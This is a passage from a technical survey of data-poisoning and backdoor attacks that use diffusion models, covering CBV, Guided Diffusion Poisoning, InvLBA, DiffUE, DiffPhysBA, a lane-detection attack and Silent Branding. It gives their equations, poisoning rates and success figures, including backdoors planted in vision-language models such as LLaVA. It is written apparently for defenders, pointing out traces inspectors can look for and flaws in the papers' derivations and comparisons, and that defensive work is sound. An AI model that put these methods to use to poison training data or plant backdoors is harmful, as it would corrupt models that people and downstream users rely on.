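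AdvDiffVLM uses the same kind of heatmap for nearly the opposite purpose. Guo, Pang and colleagues found that steering alone left obvious traces in particular areas, so they spread the changes over the whole picture in small blocks and keep more of the original in the regions that matter most to the classifier. CBV concentrates its changes in those regions and leaves the rest alone. Both groups say their choice makes the pictures look more natural, but neither tests it against the other. Because the two methods place their changes differently, an inspector can't assume that diffusion poison is always in the subject of the photograph.

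### Deriving the guided score and checking its sign

The guided score follows from Bayes' rule. Let $y$ stand for the goal, here a match with the triggered picture and its text. The probability of a noisy image $x_t$, given that goal, is

$$p(x_t\mid y)=\frac{p(x_t)\,p(y\mid x_t)}{p(y)}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The term $\log p(y)$ doesn't depend on the image, so it disappears when one takes the gradient with respect to $x_t$:

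$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)+\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t).$$

CLIP doesn't supply a probability, only similarities. To get from this formula to CBV's, one treats the weighted similarities as if they were the log-probability of the goal, apart from a constant:

$$\log p(y\mid x_t)=\lambda_I\cos\big(\phi(\hat{x}_0),\phi(x_{\text{trig}})\big)+\lambda_T\cos\big(\phi(\hat{x}_0),\psi(y_{\text{trig}})\big)+\text{constant}.$$

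The gradient of the right-hand side is the steering term in $s'$, leaving aside the mask.

This last step is a rough simplification. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) explains that an exact calculation would evaluate the goal on every clean image that could have produced the noisy one, then average the results. Methods of this type instead evaluate the goal once, on a blurred average of those images. Shen and colleagues note that the result isn't an approximation to the exact quantity. They justify the method instead by proving that, under certain assumptions, each guidance step still lowers the loss.

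CBV's paper gives two versions of the guided score that disagree. Its Equation 9 and its algorithm add the steering term, as above. Its theoretical analysis, in Equations 12 and 13, subtracts it and ends with

$$-\left(\frac{n_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}+\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y_{\text{trig}}\mid x_t)\right).$$

The plus sign is correct. Dhariwal and Nichol add the term, as does the earlier paper *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), which derives guidance differently. An example with a single number $x$ in place of an image confirms the sign. Suppose $\log p(x)=-x^2/2$ plus a constant, which peaks at 0 and has slope $-x$, and the goal becomes more probable as $x$ rises, with $\log p(y\mid x)=x$ plus a constant, which has slope 1. Adding the slopes gives $-x+1$, which is zero at $x=1$, so the peak moves to a value where the goal is more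 probable. Subtracting gives $-x-1$, which moves the peak to $-1$, where the goal is less probable.

The minus sign comes from differentiating with respect to the wrong image. CBV's analysis begins with a single denoising step, in which the generator chooses the next image $x_{t-1}$ when the current one, $x_t$, is already fixed. Bayes' rule for that step is

$$p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y)=\frac{p(y\mid x_{t-1})\,p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p(y\mid x_t)}.$$

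The generator is choosing $x_{t-1}$, so the gradient has to be taken with respect to $x_{t-1}$. The denominator is then constant, as Dhariwal and Nichol point out in their derivation, and the goal enters through the numerator with a plus sign. CBV's analysis instead takes the gradient with respect to $x_t$, which makes $p(y\mid x_{t-1})$ constant and leaves the denominator, whose logarithm has a minus sign. Equation 12 is therefore algebraically correct, but it describes how the probability of a given next image would change if the current image were different. Equation 13 mistakenly uses this gradient as a direction for sampling.

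Guo, Pang and colleagues published the same derivation with the same minus sign, and CBV's paper cites them for one of its steps. Followed literally, Equation 13 would steer the dog photograph away from the triggered picture. CBV's high success rates suggest that its experiments used the plus sign, so the error probably doesn't affect the results. But a defender who rebuilt the attack from Equation 13 to test a filter would produce poison that hardly works, and might wrongly conclude that the filter had stopped it.

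### Why the redrawn dog still looks like a dog

At each denoising step, the original score pulls the picture towards real photographs while CLIP's gradient pulls it towards the triggered picture. The score does little to oppose changes that could belong in a photograph of a dog, such as different lighting on the fur. Clean photographs seldom contain isolated speckle, so the next steps tend to remove it along with the rest of the noise. The features of the triggered picture therefore survive best as plausible content. Noise attacks lack this pull towards real photographs.

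Experiments by Guo, Pang and colleagues give this explanation some support. They compared AdvDiffVLM with AdvDiffuser, an earlier attack that adds computed noise directly to the half-finished picture during denoising. Against the vision-language model BLIP-2, AdvDiffVLM succeeded 66.7% of the time and AdvDiffuser at most 10.4%. Guo, Pang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the generator, which weakened AdvDiffuser's high-frequency noise as it denoised, and part to AdvDiffuser's mask, which restricted the area it could change. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of denoising.

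However, a low loss doesn't guarantee that the picture shows anything recognisable. Shen and colleagues tried to make a diffusion model draw an indigo bird by following the gradients of an ordinary image classifier. In one failed attempt, the loss fell as low as in a successful one, but the picture didn't show the bird. They attribute this to adversarial gradients, which are directions that change a network's output without changing what the image shows. Dhariwal and Nichol had trained their classifier on noisy images, which smooths its gradients. Shen and colleagues found that gradients from such a classifier visibly resembled the requested class, while those from an off-the-shelf classifier did not. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance (2022)* points out that even ordinary classifier guidance can be read as an adversarial attack on the classifier.

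CBV takes its gradients from an off-the-shelf CLIP model, so they are probably partly adversarial. That would be a flaw for someone trying to generate a picture of a bird, but it helps a poisoner, because a dog that visibly turned into a person would no longer match its caption. Some of what CBV plants may therefore be faint texture that affects CLIP's output and survives denoising but means nothing to a human viewer. Gradients added near the end of sampling are most likely to leave such texture, since few denoising steps remain to remove it.

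The backgrounds in CBV's pictures are clean because the mask keeps the original pixels everywhere except the dog. An attacker could also confine computed noise to the dog, but Guo and colleagues don't report trying this. Their example pictures therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from the diffusion model and how much from keeping the background unchanged.

### What happens when the settings change

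Guo and colleagues varied most parts of the method one at a time. They counted a triggered input as a success if the model's answer contained the attacker's chosen word. Removing the text guidance lowered the success rate from 85.77% to 74.47% on LLaVA and from 83.83% to 72.09% on MiniGPT-v2, both vision-language models. These rates probably come from captioning, though the paper describes the test as question answering, because the higher figure for each model exactly matches its captioning result elsewhere in the paper.

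The text describes what the triggered picture shows and presumably leaves out the noise pattern. If so, the extra 11 or 12 points come from making the dog look more like a person to CLIP, not from containing more of the pattern. The victim model might then start to call people dogs even when the trigger is absent. Guo and colleagues show examples in which this doesn't happen, but don't report how often it does. They do report that on ordinary pictures CIDEr, a score for how closely a model's captions agree with human ones, fell from 131.2 for a clean LLaVA to 121.1 for the poisoned one. That score is an average over all kinds of pictures, so it can't show whether the errors are mainly in captions for pictures of people.

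The choice of trigger made only a modest difference. On MSCOCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, the attack succeeded 84.27% of the time with the universal perturbation, 78.40% with a simple patch and 74.16% with plain noise. Most of the attack's strength must therefore come from the redrawn training pictures, so a defender can't rule out the attack just because the suspected trigger is crude.

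The attack on LLaVA succeeded about 60% of the time when 2% of the training data was poisoned, and nearly 80% of the time at 4%. Higher rates also damaged the model's performance on ordinary inputs, so Guo and colleagues settled on 5%. Even 2% of a web-scale collection is a lot for an outsider to control, but they assume the attacker publishes a small dataset, where it is not.

Removing the mask let the changes spread into the background. The table shows how similar the poisoned images are to their originals on MSCOCO. Its last row covers a separate test in which Guo and colleagues used four different networks to draw the mask.

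| CBV poison | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the mask | not reported | 0.714 | 0.238 |
| Without the mask | not reported | 0.551 | 0.265 |
| With masks from four networks | 22.8 to 24.0 | 0.701 to 0.715 | 0.251 to 0.280 |

SSIM improves by a large margin for all four networks. Any gain in LPIPS is doubtful, because masked images in the second test scored from slightly better to slightly worse than the unmasked ones in the first.

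CBV's pictures can look natural and still differ considerably from their originals. With the default mask network, PSNR was 23.8 decibels, just below 24.0, the lowest value possible when no pixel value changes by more than 16 steps out of 255. The pictures therefore have at least as much pixel error as the noisiest ones that limit allows, even though part of each is unchanged. If the mask covered a third of the picture, the typical change inside it would be about 28 steps. Some of that error may come from the redrawing itself and carry no poison, but the measurements don't separate the two. Guo and colleagues' formal objective limits visual distance, but the algorithm never measures it. In practice, only the mask, the amount of noise and the strength of the guidance keep the picture close to its original.

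The attack also depends on the number of denoising steps and the strength of the guidance. With too few steps, the generator has little chance to build in the triggered features. As the number of steps grew, the success rate rose and then levelled off, while SSIM kept falling. Guo and colleagues warn that too many steps can introduce visible artefacts. Stronger image or text guidance raised the success rate up to a point, beyond which both the success rate and the poisoned model's performance on ordinary inputs declined.

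SSIM fell steadily as either kind of guidance grew stronger. Guo and colleagues report that LPIPS also fell and treat both trends as a loss of quality, but a lower LPIPS means a closer match to the original. The two measures therefore conflict, and only inspecting the images could show which is more accurate.

Other choices made little difference. The captioning success rate on LLaVA changed by less than two points with either a different network for drawing the mask or a different diffusion model (Stable Diffusion 2.1 or the larger SDXL in place of Stable Diffusion 1.4). The attack also worked for six other pairs of words, such as "car" and "jellyfish", with captioning success between 84% and 88%. A defender therefore gains little from looking for one particular generator or substitution.

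## Other uses of diffusion models: new base images, altered latent codes and inserted objects

CBV uses a diffusion model to redraw part of a real photograph. Other researchers have used diffusion models to generate new base images for noise attacks, to alter an image's latent code (its compressed representation), and to insert objects into a scene. Nearly all of these attacks still need a surrogate model, though some use it for much less than computing the poison. They also leave different traces, most of which someone looking for speckle in a clear sky would miss.

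### New base images for a noise attack

The success of a noise attack depends partly on its base images, the pictures it starts from. Sleeper Agent picks photographs that produce large training gradients, but it is limited to existing ones. Guided Diffusion Poisoning, the 2024 attack by Souri and colleagues, generates base images to suit the attack.

Take the otter that an attacker wants a classifier to call a Labrador retriever. In the first stage, a diffusion model generates Labradors while two gradients steer it. One comes from an ordinary classifier and keeps the pictures recognisable as Labradors. The other comes from the gradient-matching objective $J$, computed on a surrogate, and pulls the pictures towards effective poison. In outline, the predicted noise becomes

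$$\hat{n}=n_\theta(x_t,t)+s_1\nabla_{x_t}L_{\text{class}}+s_2\nabla_{x_t}J .$$

Souri and colleagues keep the poisoning strength $s_2$ very low, because a high value would turn the dogs into otters. They also changed the objective so that each image has to match the attacker's gradient by itself, not just as part of a total, which they found improved the images.

In the second stage, the attacker runs an ordinary noise attack, Witches' Brew or Sleeper Agent, on the generated Labradors, within the usual noise budget. In the third stage, the attacker keeps only the images with the lowest poisoning loss. These replace randomly chosen clean pictures of the same class, so the training set stays the same size.

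The table compares this method with two older attacks that start from real photographs. The comparison is with Witches' Brew when the aim is to misclassify one chosen picture, and with Sleeper Agent when the aim is to plant a backdoor. The surrogate and victim are both ResNet-18 networks.

| Aim and dataset | Poisoned images | Budget | Older attack | Guided Diffusion Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
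| One picture, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 16/255 | 0% | 30% |
| One picture, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 16/255 | 20% | 70% |
| One picture, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 12/255 | 0% | 40% |
| One picture, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 8/255 | 0% | 10% |
| One picture, ImageNet | 50 | 8/255 | 0% | 40% |
| One picture, ImageNet | 100 | 16/255 | 20% | 80% |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 16/255 | 29.11% | 47.71% |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 8/255 | 6.91% | 12.89% |
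| Backdoor, ImageNet | 100 | 16/255 | 3.50% | 14.00% |

Each result for a single picture averages ten random pairings of a picture with a false class, so a 10-point gap may reflect only one pairing. The 10% success rate at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence, but gaps of 40 to 60 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

Better base images let an attacker use less noise. With 50 images at 12/255, Guided Diffusion Poisoning succeeded twice as often as Witches' Brew did at 16/255. Some of this gain may come from the third stage, which chooses from a surplus of finished poison images that Witches' Brew did not have. Souri and colleagues don't report results for unguided or unfiltered images, so each part's contribution is unknown.

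The attack still depends on the surrogate. With 100 poisoned images computed on ResNet-18, it succeeded 52.5% of the time against the closely related ResNet-34 but only 13.75% against MobileNet-V2, which has a different design. The attack also needs a diffusion model trained on the same kind of data as the victim, which Souri and colleagues list as a limitation because of the resources this requires.

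Someone inspecting these images can expect traces of both the image generator and the ordinary bounded noise added to its output. Only the attacker has the generated picture without the noise, so nobody else can check whether the noise stays within its limit. The images may also share colours with the attacker's target. When Souri and colleagues used the same target picture to generate base images for several classes, all of them took on colours similar to the target's. A group of Labrador pictures with the same odd colours would be a clue, but a weak one when only 50 images in 50,000 are poisoned.

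### One shift for every poisoned image

People with few training images sometimes use a diffusion model to generate variations of them, which is called generative data augmentation. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who can tamper with that step. Their attack, InvLBA, changes the latent code while Stable Diffusion is generating the image, instead of adding noise to the pixels.

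The generator first encodes a real photograph and mixes in noise, giving a noisy latent code $z_t$. The attacker then changes this code by

$$z_t'=(1+w)\,z_t+b,$$

where $w$ scales the code and $b$ shifts it. All the poisoned images share the same $w$ and $b$, which together act as the trigger.

The attacker learns $w$ and $b$ with a surrogate classifier $F$, whose own parameters stay fixed. Following gradients back through dozens of denoising steps is impractical, so Xiang and colleagues jump straight to the estimate of the clean image, which they decode:

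$$x'=\mathrm{Dec}\!\left(\frac{z_t'-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;n_\theta(z_t',t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\right),\qquad \min_{w,b}\sum_{x}L\big(F(x'),c\big).$$

Here $c$ is the attacker's chosen class, and the sum runs over the original photographs of every class. The attacker looks for a single change that makes the surrogate assign any picture to class $c$.

To make the poison, the attacker applies the change only to pictures that belong to class $c$, so their labels remain correct. Xiang and colleagues make the change partway through denoising. By then the rough layout of the picture exists, and the remaining steps, which run as usual, tend to hide the alteration. A limit $\rho$ keeps each number in the changed latent code close to its original value but sets no fixed cap on how much a pixel may change.

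The attack succeeded on an average of 71.74% of triggered test images across six datasets. It did best on small samples of CIFAR-10 (98.27%) and of CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces (97.56%), and worst on a set of 196 car models (39.91%). Narcissus had the highest average among the older attacks, at 25.31%. The surrogate and victim had the same design in these tests. When Xiang and colleagues tried three other victim designs on three of the datasets, success ranged from 50.00% to 98.19%.

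The poisoning rate was 20% of the target class, which is 2% of all training images in a balanced set of ten classes and roughly 0.1% in one of 196 car models. An inspector who sampled the whole set at random would see few poisoned images, but one who checked each class in turn would find that they made up a fifth of the target class.

Xiang and colleagues have an explanation for the weakness of pixel noise on generated images. They measure how confident a clean model remains, on average, that pictures of the target class belong there after the attacker has added the trigger:

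$$\mathcal{M}=\mathbb{E}_{x\text{ in class }c}\big[f_c(x+P(x))\big],$$

where $f_c$ is the clean model's confidence in class $c$ and $P(x)$ is the change that the trigger makes. If this number is high, the ordinary features of the picture still reveal its class, and the victim has little reason to learn the trigger. They then use an earlier theorem to show that a higher value loosens an upper bound on the backdoor's error.

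A looser upper bound doesn't mean that the error rises, and their measurements only partly support the explanation. On a dataset of pet breeds, the value for older triggers was almost the same on real images (0.29) as on generated ones (0.30), yet the success rate of one such attack, COMBAT, fell from 18.08% to 4.40%. On a ten-class sample of ImageNet, InvLBA had a less favourable value (0.38) than older triggers on real photographs (0.33) but still succeeded far more often.

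InvLBA's training rule also seems to conflict with the theory, because it rewards changes that raise the surrogate's confidence in class $c$, whereas the theory favours a trigger that lowers a clean model's confidence in that class. A change that makes every picture look more like class $c$ to the surrogate might fool some classifiers without any poisoning. Xiang and colleagues don't report how often clean models mistake triggered pictures for class $c$, so their success rates can't show how much of the effect the victim model learned from the poison.

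Traces of the generator won't distinguish these poisoned images, because Stable Diffusion also made the clean images alongside them in an augmented dataset. Looking for the change that the poisoned images share is more promising. If that change survives the later denoising, the poisoned images should differ from others in their class in a similar way, and software could look for that common difference in their features or latent codes.

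### Making photographs unlearnable

Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *DiffUE*, alter latent codes to protect photographs from unauthorised training. They use a diffusion autoencoder, which splits a photograph $x_0$ into two codes. A semantic code of 512 numbers, $\mathcal{E}(x_0)$, describes overall properties such as a smile or the lighting, and a second code, $x_T$, stores the fine detail. DiffUE leaves the detail alone and adds a small shift $z_\delta$ to the semantic code before decoding:

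$$x_u=\mathcal{D}\big(\mathcal{E}(x_0)+z_\delta,\;x_T\big),\qquad \|z_\delta\|_p\le\rho .$$

The image owner computes a separate shift for each photograph by solving

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{z_\delta}L\big(F(x_u;\theta),y\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the surrogate $F$ and $y$ is the correct label. Both minimisations lower the training loss. The surrogate gets better at classifying the pictures while the shifts make the pictures easier to classify, until the surrogate gets more than 99% of them right. The shifts give any model that later trains on these pictures a shortcut to a loss near zero. The inner step is the signed-gradient loop of the noise attacks, applied to 512 semantic numbers in place of the pixels.

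When Meerza and colleagues used DiffUE to protect the whole CIFAR-10 training set, a model trained on it scored 10.79% on clean test images, compared with 95.64% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The original unlearnable-example method, which adds noise to pixels, did about as well on CIFAR-10, at 11.98%, and slightly better than DiffUE on two other datasets. DiffUE's semantic shift helps mainly when someone tries to undo the protection, for instance by training on deliberately perturbed copies of the images.

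The protection also works on one class at a time. When only the frog images were altered, the trained model mistook frogs for horses, dogs or cats and performed normally on the other classes. Someone who checks only overall accuracy could miss this, because even complete failure on one class in ten lowers it by at most ten percentage points.

Meerza and colleagues chose the size of the shift to correspond to a maximum pixel change of 4/255, which they measured by changing 50 of the 512 numbers in the latent codes of 2,000 images from each dataset. But their method can change all 512 numbers, and the PSNR they report for finished images is lower than a 4/255 limit would allow, so 4/255 is not a true cap on pixel changes.

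In an optional version, the owner hides the protection inside an edit that anyone can see. An extra term in the loss,

$$\gamma\,\big(1-\cos(z_\delta,z_M)\big),$$

favours shifts in a chosen direction $z_M$, such as the one that adds a smile or curls the hair. The weight $\gamma$ controls how strongly. After training on portraits altered to have curly hair, a classifier that had to label people as men or women was right 51.8% of the time, close to a coin toss. A viewer might well notice the new hairstyle but would have no reason to connect it with data poisoning.

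The decoder redraws the entire photograph, so any trace of generation should cover the whole image, without the boundary that CBV leaves around a redrawn dog. The other likely signs are slight changes in tone or lighting, which are hard to judge without the original.

### Adding an object that belongs in the scene

An attacker can also poison a picture with a visible object, provided it looks ordinary. *DiffPhysBA* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a purple shoulder bag as the trigger in an attack on person re-identification models, which match pictures of the same person across surveillance cameras. The attacker adds the bag digitally to training pictures and later carries a real one past a camera. The model should then mistake the attacker for a chosen target person.

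Software that estimates body pose finds the area between shoulder and wrist, and a diffusion model paints the bag there, guided by a caption and a reference photograph of the bag. The generator had learned from general pictures and tended to paint bags that didn't suit small, blurry surveillance images. Sun and colleagues therefore steer the denoising with a re-identification model $F$ of their own, using the loss

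$$L_{\text{ID}}=\lambda\Big[H\big(y,F(\hat{x}_0)\big)+\sum_i H\big(y,F(\hat{x}_{0,i})\big)\Big].$$

Here $y$ is the person's true identity, $H$ is the usual classification loss, $\lambda$ is a weight, and $\hat{x}_{0,i}$ is the $i$-th horizontal strip of the estimated picture. They add another term when a face needs protecting. The surrogate is used here to keep the person recognisable while the bag is inserted.

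Sun and colleagues tested the attack with real bags, using 2,478 photographs of 141 volunteers with and without the bag. They counted an attack as successful when the target person appeared among the model's top ten matches. For one victim model, pasting the bag into the training pictures gave a 43.80% success rate. Painting it in with the diffusion model raised this to 57.92%, and adding the guidance raised it to 69.40%, so the diffusion model and the guidance both seem to help.

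Across six victim designs trained on Market-1501, a standard set of pedestrian pictures, success rates ranged from 69.40% to 94.40% with real bags and were above 95% for every design with generated bags. The abstract gives a success rate above 90% for both kinds of bag, but with real bags, only two of the six designs exceeded 90% on Market-1501, and none did on a larger dataset.

The poisoning rate was 20%, so many training pictures contained a similar purple bag. The main text doesn't specify whether the attacker also changes the identity labels. If pictures of other people carrying the bag are labeled as the target, a reviewer could notice that they show different people.

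*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) attacks the models that tell a self-driving car where the lanes are. The trigger is a patch of mud or a traffic cone added to the image of the road. When it is present, the model is meant to output no lanes, or lanes shifted 60 pixels to one side or rotated by 9 degrees.

They use a surrogate with the same design as the victim, but only to decide where the object should go. For each position $(i,j)$ in the picture, they add up the size of the gradient over the colour channels $k$:

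$$M(i,j)=\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,j,k}}\right| .$$

Where the value is high, a small change has a large effect on the loss $L$. They choose a loss to suit the aim, such as one for whether a lane exists or one for where it runs. They then search the road surface for the patch with the highest values.

An image editor built on a diffusion model adds the object from a prompt such as "Add a small traffic cone". The editor restricts changes to the chosen patch at every second denoising step. Two further losses are meant to keep nearby lane markings and vehicles intact, because without them the editor sometimes bent the markings or left vehicles incomplete. The loss for the surroundings is printed as SSIM itself, but lowering SSIM would make the surroundings less like the original, so the experiments presumably used one minus SSIM.

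With 10% of the data poisoned, the mud trigger's average success rate over the three aims ranged from 66.50% to 76.41% across four lane detectors on pictures of city driving. On simpler motorway scenes, the range was 80.66% to 95.43%. In one test of the sideways shift, poisoning 1% of the city data still gave a success rate of 64.27%. Liao and colleagues also put real cones on closed roads and took 100 photographs, 57% of which produced the intended error.

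The surrogate contributed little to these results. In tests on two detectors, placing the mud at random instead of using the surrogate lowered success by 0.7 to 7.5 points, depending on the detector and the aim. An attacker with no surrogate could therefore do nearly as well, so keeping the lane detector's design secret gives a defender little protection.

Two clues could reveal these poisoned images even if the cones look realistic. The attacker has to supply false lane labels to teach the model false lanes, which makes this dirty-label poison. A reviewer who draws the labelled lanes over the photograph would see that they are missing or run beside the painted lines. The number of cones is also suspicious, because Liao and colleagues found cone-like shapes in only 129 clean images, whereas poisoning 1% of the city data takes 177.

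### Logos without a trigger

In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) poison text-to-image models so that a company's logo appears in the generated pictures without the user typing any special word. In a first experiment, they trained Stable Diffusion XL on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that never mentioned it. The toy then appeared in pictures generated from unrelated prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene". The model probably learns to include the toy in pictures generally, because no word in the captions accounts for it.

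To insert a logo, the attacker first trains a copy of Stable Diffusion XL to draw it. The attacker then uses that model to edit each picture several times, adding a little noise and prompting for the logo each time, until the logo appears, perhaps on a backpack or a mug. The attacker treats this as a natural place for the logo and uses detection software to mark the region. The attacker then redraws only that region in the original picture, matching the style of its surroundings. A final pass enlarges the logo and sharpens its details.

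The diffusion model draws the logo, and detection software checks that it is there. This process doesn't use a surrogate gradient or calculate how a victim model will respond. Jang and colleagues also left out pictures where the logo would stand out, such as smooth snowfields, and prioritized busy images.

The attack needs a lot of poisoned data. Jang and colleagues poisoned two datasets, one of 3,000 high-quality generated pictures and one of 78 tarot cards, and counted how many of 100 new pictures contained the logo.

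| Share of training pictures with the logo | Logo appears, generated pictures | Logo appears, tarot cards |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.50% | 14.25% |
| 50% | 25.63% | 21.25% |
| 100% | 45.00% | 39.68% |

Such high shares are realistic only if the attacker publishes the whole dataset and waits for people to download it, the situation Jang and colleagues have in mind. Tying the logo to a phrase or an object requires a far smaller share of poisoned images. When they put the logo only in pictures whose captions included "4K, high quality", poisoning 5% of the data made it appear in 45.5% of the pictures generated with that phrase. When they tied it to backpacks instead, the figure was 48.5%.

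The poison can also spread from one model to another. Jang and colleagues trained a second model on images generated by the first, and it also produced the logo. Someone can therefore assemble a poisoned dataset without knowing about the attack.

The captions remain accurate, so checking them won't expose the poison. PSNR doesn't help much either. The poisoned pictures in the larger dataset averaged 24.8 decibels, close to the lowest value that noise at 16/255 can produce, although a small logo on a backpack looks nothing like speckle. A single unfamiliar logo means little, so an inspector has to compare pictures with one another to find the same logo on hundreds of unrelated objects.

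The table sets all these designs beside CBV and the older noise attacks.

| Design | Work done by a surrogate | Limit on pixel changes | Traces to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise attacks such as Witches' Brew and Narcissus | Computes the noise | Yes, usually 8/255 or 16/255 | Speckle, clearest in smooth areas |
| CBV | Guides the redrawing towards the triggered picture | None | An altered subject on an untouched background, perhaps with a seam |
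| Guided Diffusion Poisoning | Guides the generation, then computes the noise | Yes, measured from the generated picture | Speckle on a wholly generated image, colours borrowed from the target |
| InvLBA | Learns one change to the latent code | None on pixels, a limit on the code | A similar difference in many images of one class |
| DiffUE | Computes a semantic shift for each image | None on pixels, a limit on the code | Changes in tone or visible edits, poor accuracy after training |
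| DiffPhysBA | Keeps the person recognisable | None | The same bag in many pictures, possibly under false identities |
| Lane-detection attack | Chooses where the object goes | None | Too many cones or mud patches, lane labels that don't fit the road |
| Silent Branding | None | None | The same logo on many unrelated objects |

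## Checking whether the comparison between the two methods is fair

Guo and colleagues ran the most direct test of diffusion poison against added noise. They compared CBV with ten earlier attacks on four vision-language models: LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2, Qwen-2.5-VL and InstructBLIP. After training on data that was 5% poison, the models captioned pictures in one task and answered questions about them in the other. An attack on a triggered picture of people counted as a success if the model's output contained the word "dog". The table gives the range of results across the models.

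| Attack | Success, captioning | Success, question answering | Seconds to make one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBV | 83.8–87.7% | 83.6–85.9% | 28.7 |
| Five earlier clean-label attacks, including Narcissus and Sleeper Agent | 6.6–14.6% | 5.4–13.5% | 185–218 (four attacks) |
| Shadowcast | 55.9–57.8% | 63.3–65.8% | 205 |
| Four dirty-label attacks | 88.5–94.9% | 87.7–94.5% | not reported |

CBV succeeds almost as often as the attacks that falsify captions and far more often than the earlier attacks that don't. Guo and colleagues also conclude that its images look much more natural than those of the rival attacks. The success rates and the claim about appearance need separate checks, because a choice that helps a rival attack succeed can also make that attack's images look worse.

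### What the success rates compare

The five earlier clean-label attacks may not have worked at all. Guo and colleagues don't report how often a clean model outputs "dog" for the same triggered pictures. Some photographs of people also contain dogs, and a correct caption for one of these would count as a successful attack. Unless the test excluded such photographs, part of the 5% to 15% success rate isn't due to poisoning.

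Guo and colleagues explain the failures by arguing that poison computed on a surrogate can't carry the rich content that captioning requires. A simpler explanation is that none of the five attacks was designed for captioning. Four target image classifiers and one targets video classifiers. Narcissus computes a pattern that points towards the inside of a class, but a captioning model has no classes. Sleeper Agent matches the gradient of a classification loss, whereas a captioning loss depends on every word of the caption. Running these attacks on a vision-language model therefore requires choices about how to adapt them. Guo and colleagues say only that they used the same perturbation rate and number of iterations for all the rivals and otherwise followed CBV's settings.

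Shadowcast is a better test of their explanation because it was designed for vision-language models. It also adds noise computed on a surrogate, yet it succeeded 56% to 66% of the time. Its captions are accurate, which justifies counting it as a clean-label attack. If it is counted, CBV's lead over the best earlier clean-label attack falls from at least 70 percentage points to between 19 and 32.

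Shadowcast did better in its own paper. With a pixel limit of 8/255 and only 50 poisoned pairs, about 1.4% of the training data, Xu and colleagues made LLaVA-1.5 mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden more than 95% of the time. In a second task, the model mistook a check-engine light for a low-fuel light more than 80% of the time. Their measure was also stricter, since an answer counted only if it named the false subject and didn't name the true one. But their task was easier because the attacker used the victim's own image encoder, and because a single politician or dashboard light is a narrower subject than people in general. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and they show that Shadowcast's success depends heavily on the task and settings.

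Earlier attacks are just as sensitive to test conditions. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) re-created the original tests of four attacks and then changed one condition at a time, averaging 100 trials for each result. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded 69% of the time on a network like the one in its original paper, but as little as 18% on ResNet-18. Random flips and crops during training cut the success rate of the Convex Polytope attack from 88% to 19%. Success could also change with the size of the training set even when the percentage of poisoned images stayed the same, so a fair comparison has to match both the number and the percentage of poisoned images.

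### What the diffusion model contributes

Guo and colleagues point out that CBV's two surrogates, CLIP and the network that draws the mask, are not vision-language models like the victims, so every result also tests whether the poison transfers. However, *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes LLaVA-1.5's image encoder as a version of CLIP, so one surrogate is related to part of that victim. This can't explain all of CBV's success, because CBV did about as well against InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, which have different image encoders according to Xu and colleagues.

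CBV also differs from its rivals in several ways. It takes its gradients from CLIP, uses text as well as images, has a trigger designed to disrupt CLIP, sets no limit on pixel changes and redraws the picture with a diffusion model. When Guo and colleagues removed the text guidance or used a simpler trigger, CBV still succeeded at least 72% of the time, so neither the text nor the trigger explains its whole lead. But no experiment separates the effect of the diffusion model from the effects of the other differences.

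A suitable experiment would keep CBV's surrogate, trigger and text, and replace the diffusion model with ordinary bounded noise. In the notation used earlier for CBV, the attacker would look for the noise $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\lambda_I\cos\big(\phi(x_0+\delta),\phi(x_{\text{trig}})\big)+\lambda_T\cos\big(\phi(x_0+\delta),\psi(y_{\text{trig}})\big).$$

If this noise succeeded 80% of the time at 8/255, CBV's success would be mostly due to CLIP and the choice of objective. If it did no better than Shadowcast, CBV's success would be due to the diffusion model or the lack of a pixel limit. Repeating the experiment with larger values of $\varepsilon$ would help to separate these last two explanations.

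The difference in speed is also uncertain. Guo and colleagues ran the rival attacks for 300 iterations and timed Shadowcast at 205 seconds per image, or about 0.68 seconds per iteration. Xu and colleagues ran 2,000 iterations in 86 seconds on an Nvidia A4000 graphics card, or 0.043 seconds per iteration. At that speed, 300 iterations would take 13 seconds, less than half of CBV's time. A different graphics card or a larger surrogate could explain the gap, but Guo and colleagues don't say what hardware they used. Their figure of 213 seconds per image for Narcissus is puzzling, because that attack computes a single pattern and reuses it, so the time per image should fall as the number of images grows.

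### How much noise the rivals could add

Guo and colleagues set a "perturbation rate" of 0.1 for all the rival attacks but don't define the term. If it is a pixel limit on the usual scale from 0 to 1, it allows a change of 25.5 levels, compared with the usual 8 to 16. If the software scaled pixel values from −1 to 1, as many diffusion programs do, the limit would be about 13 levels, which is within the usual range.

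The larger limit would make the rival attacks' images look much worse. Convex Polytope's original tests used 25.5/255. When Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the attack, they described a poisoned picture of an aeroplane as "extremely noisy". They found that every attack they tested became less effective at 8/255 and called for a standard limit so that researchers could compare attacks fairly.

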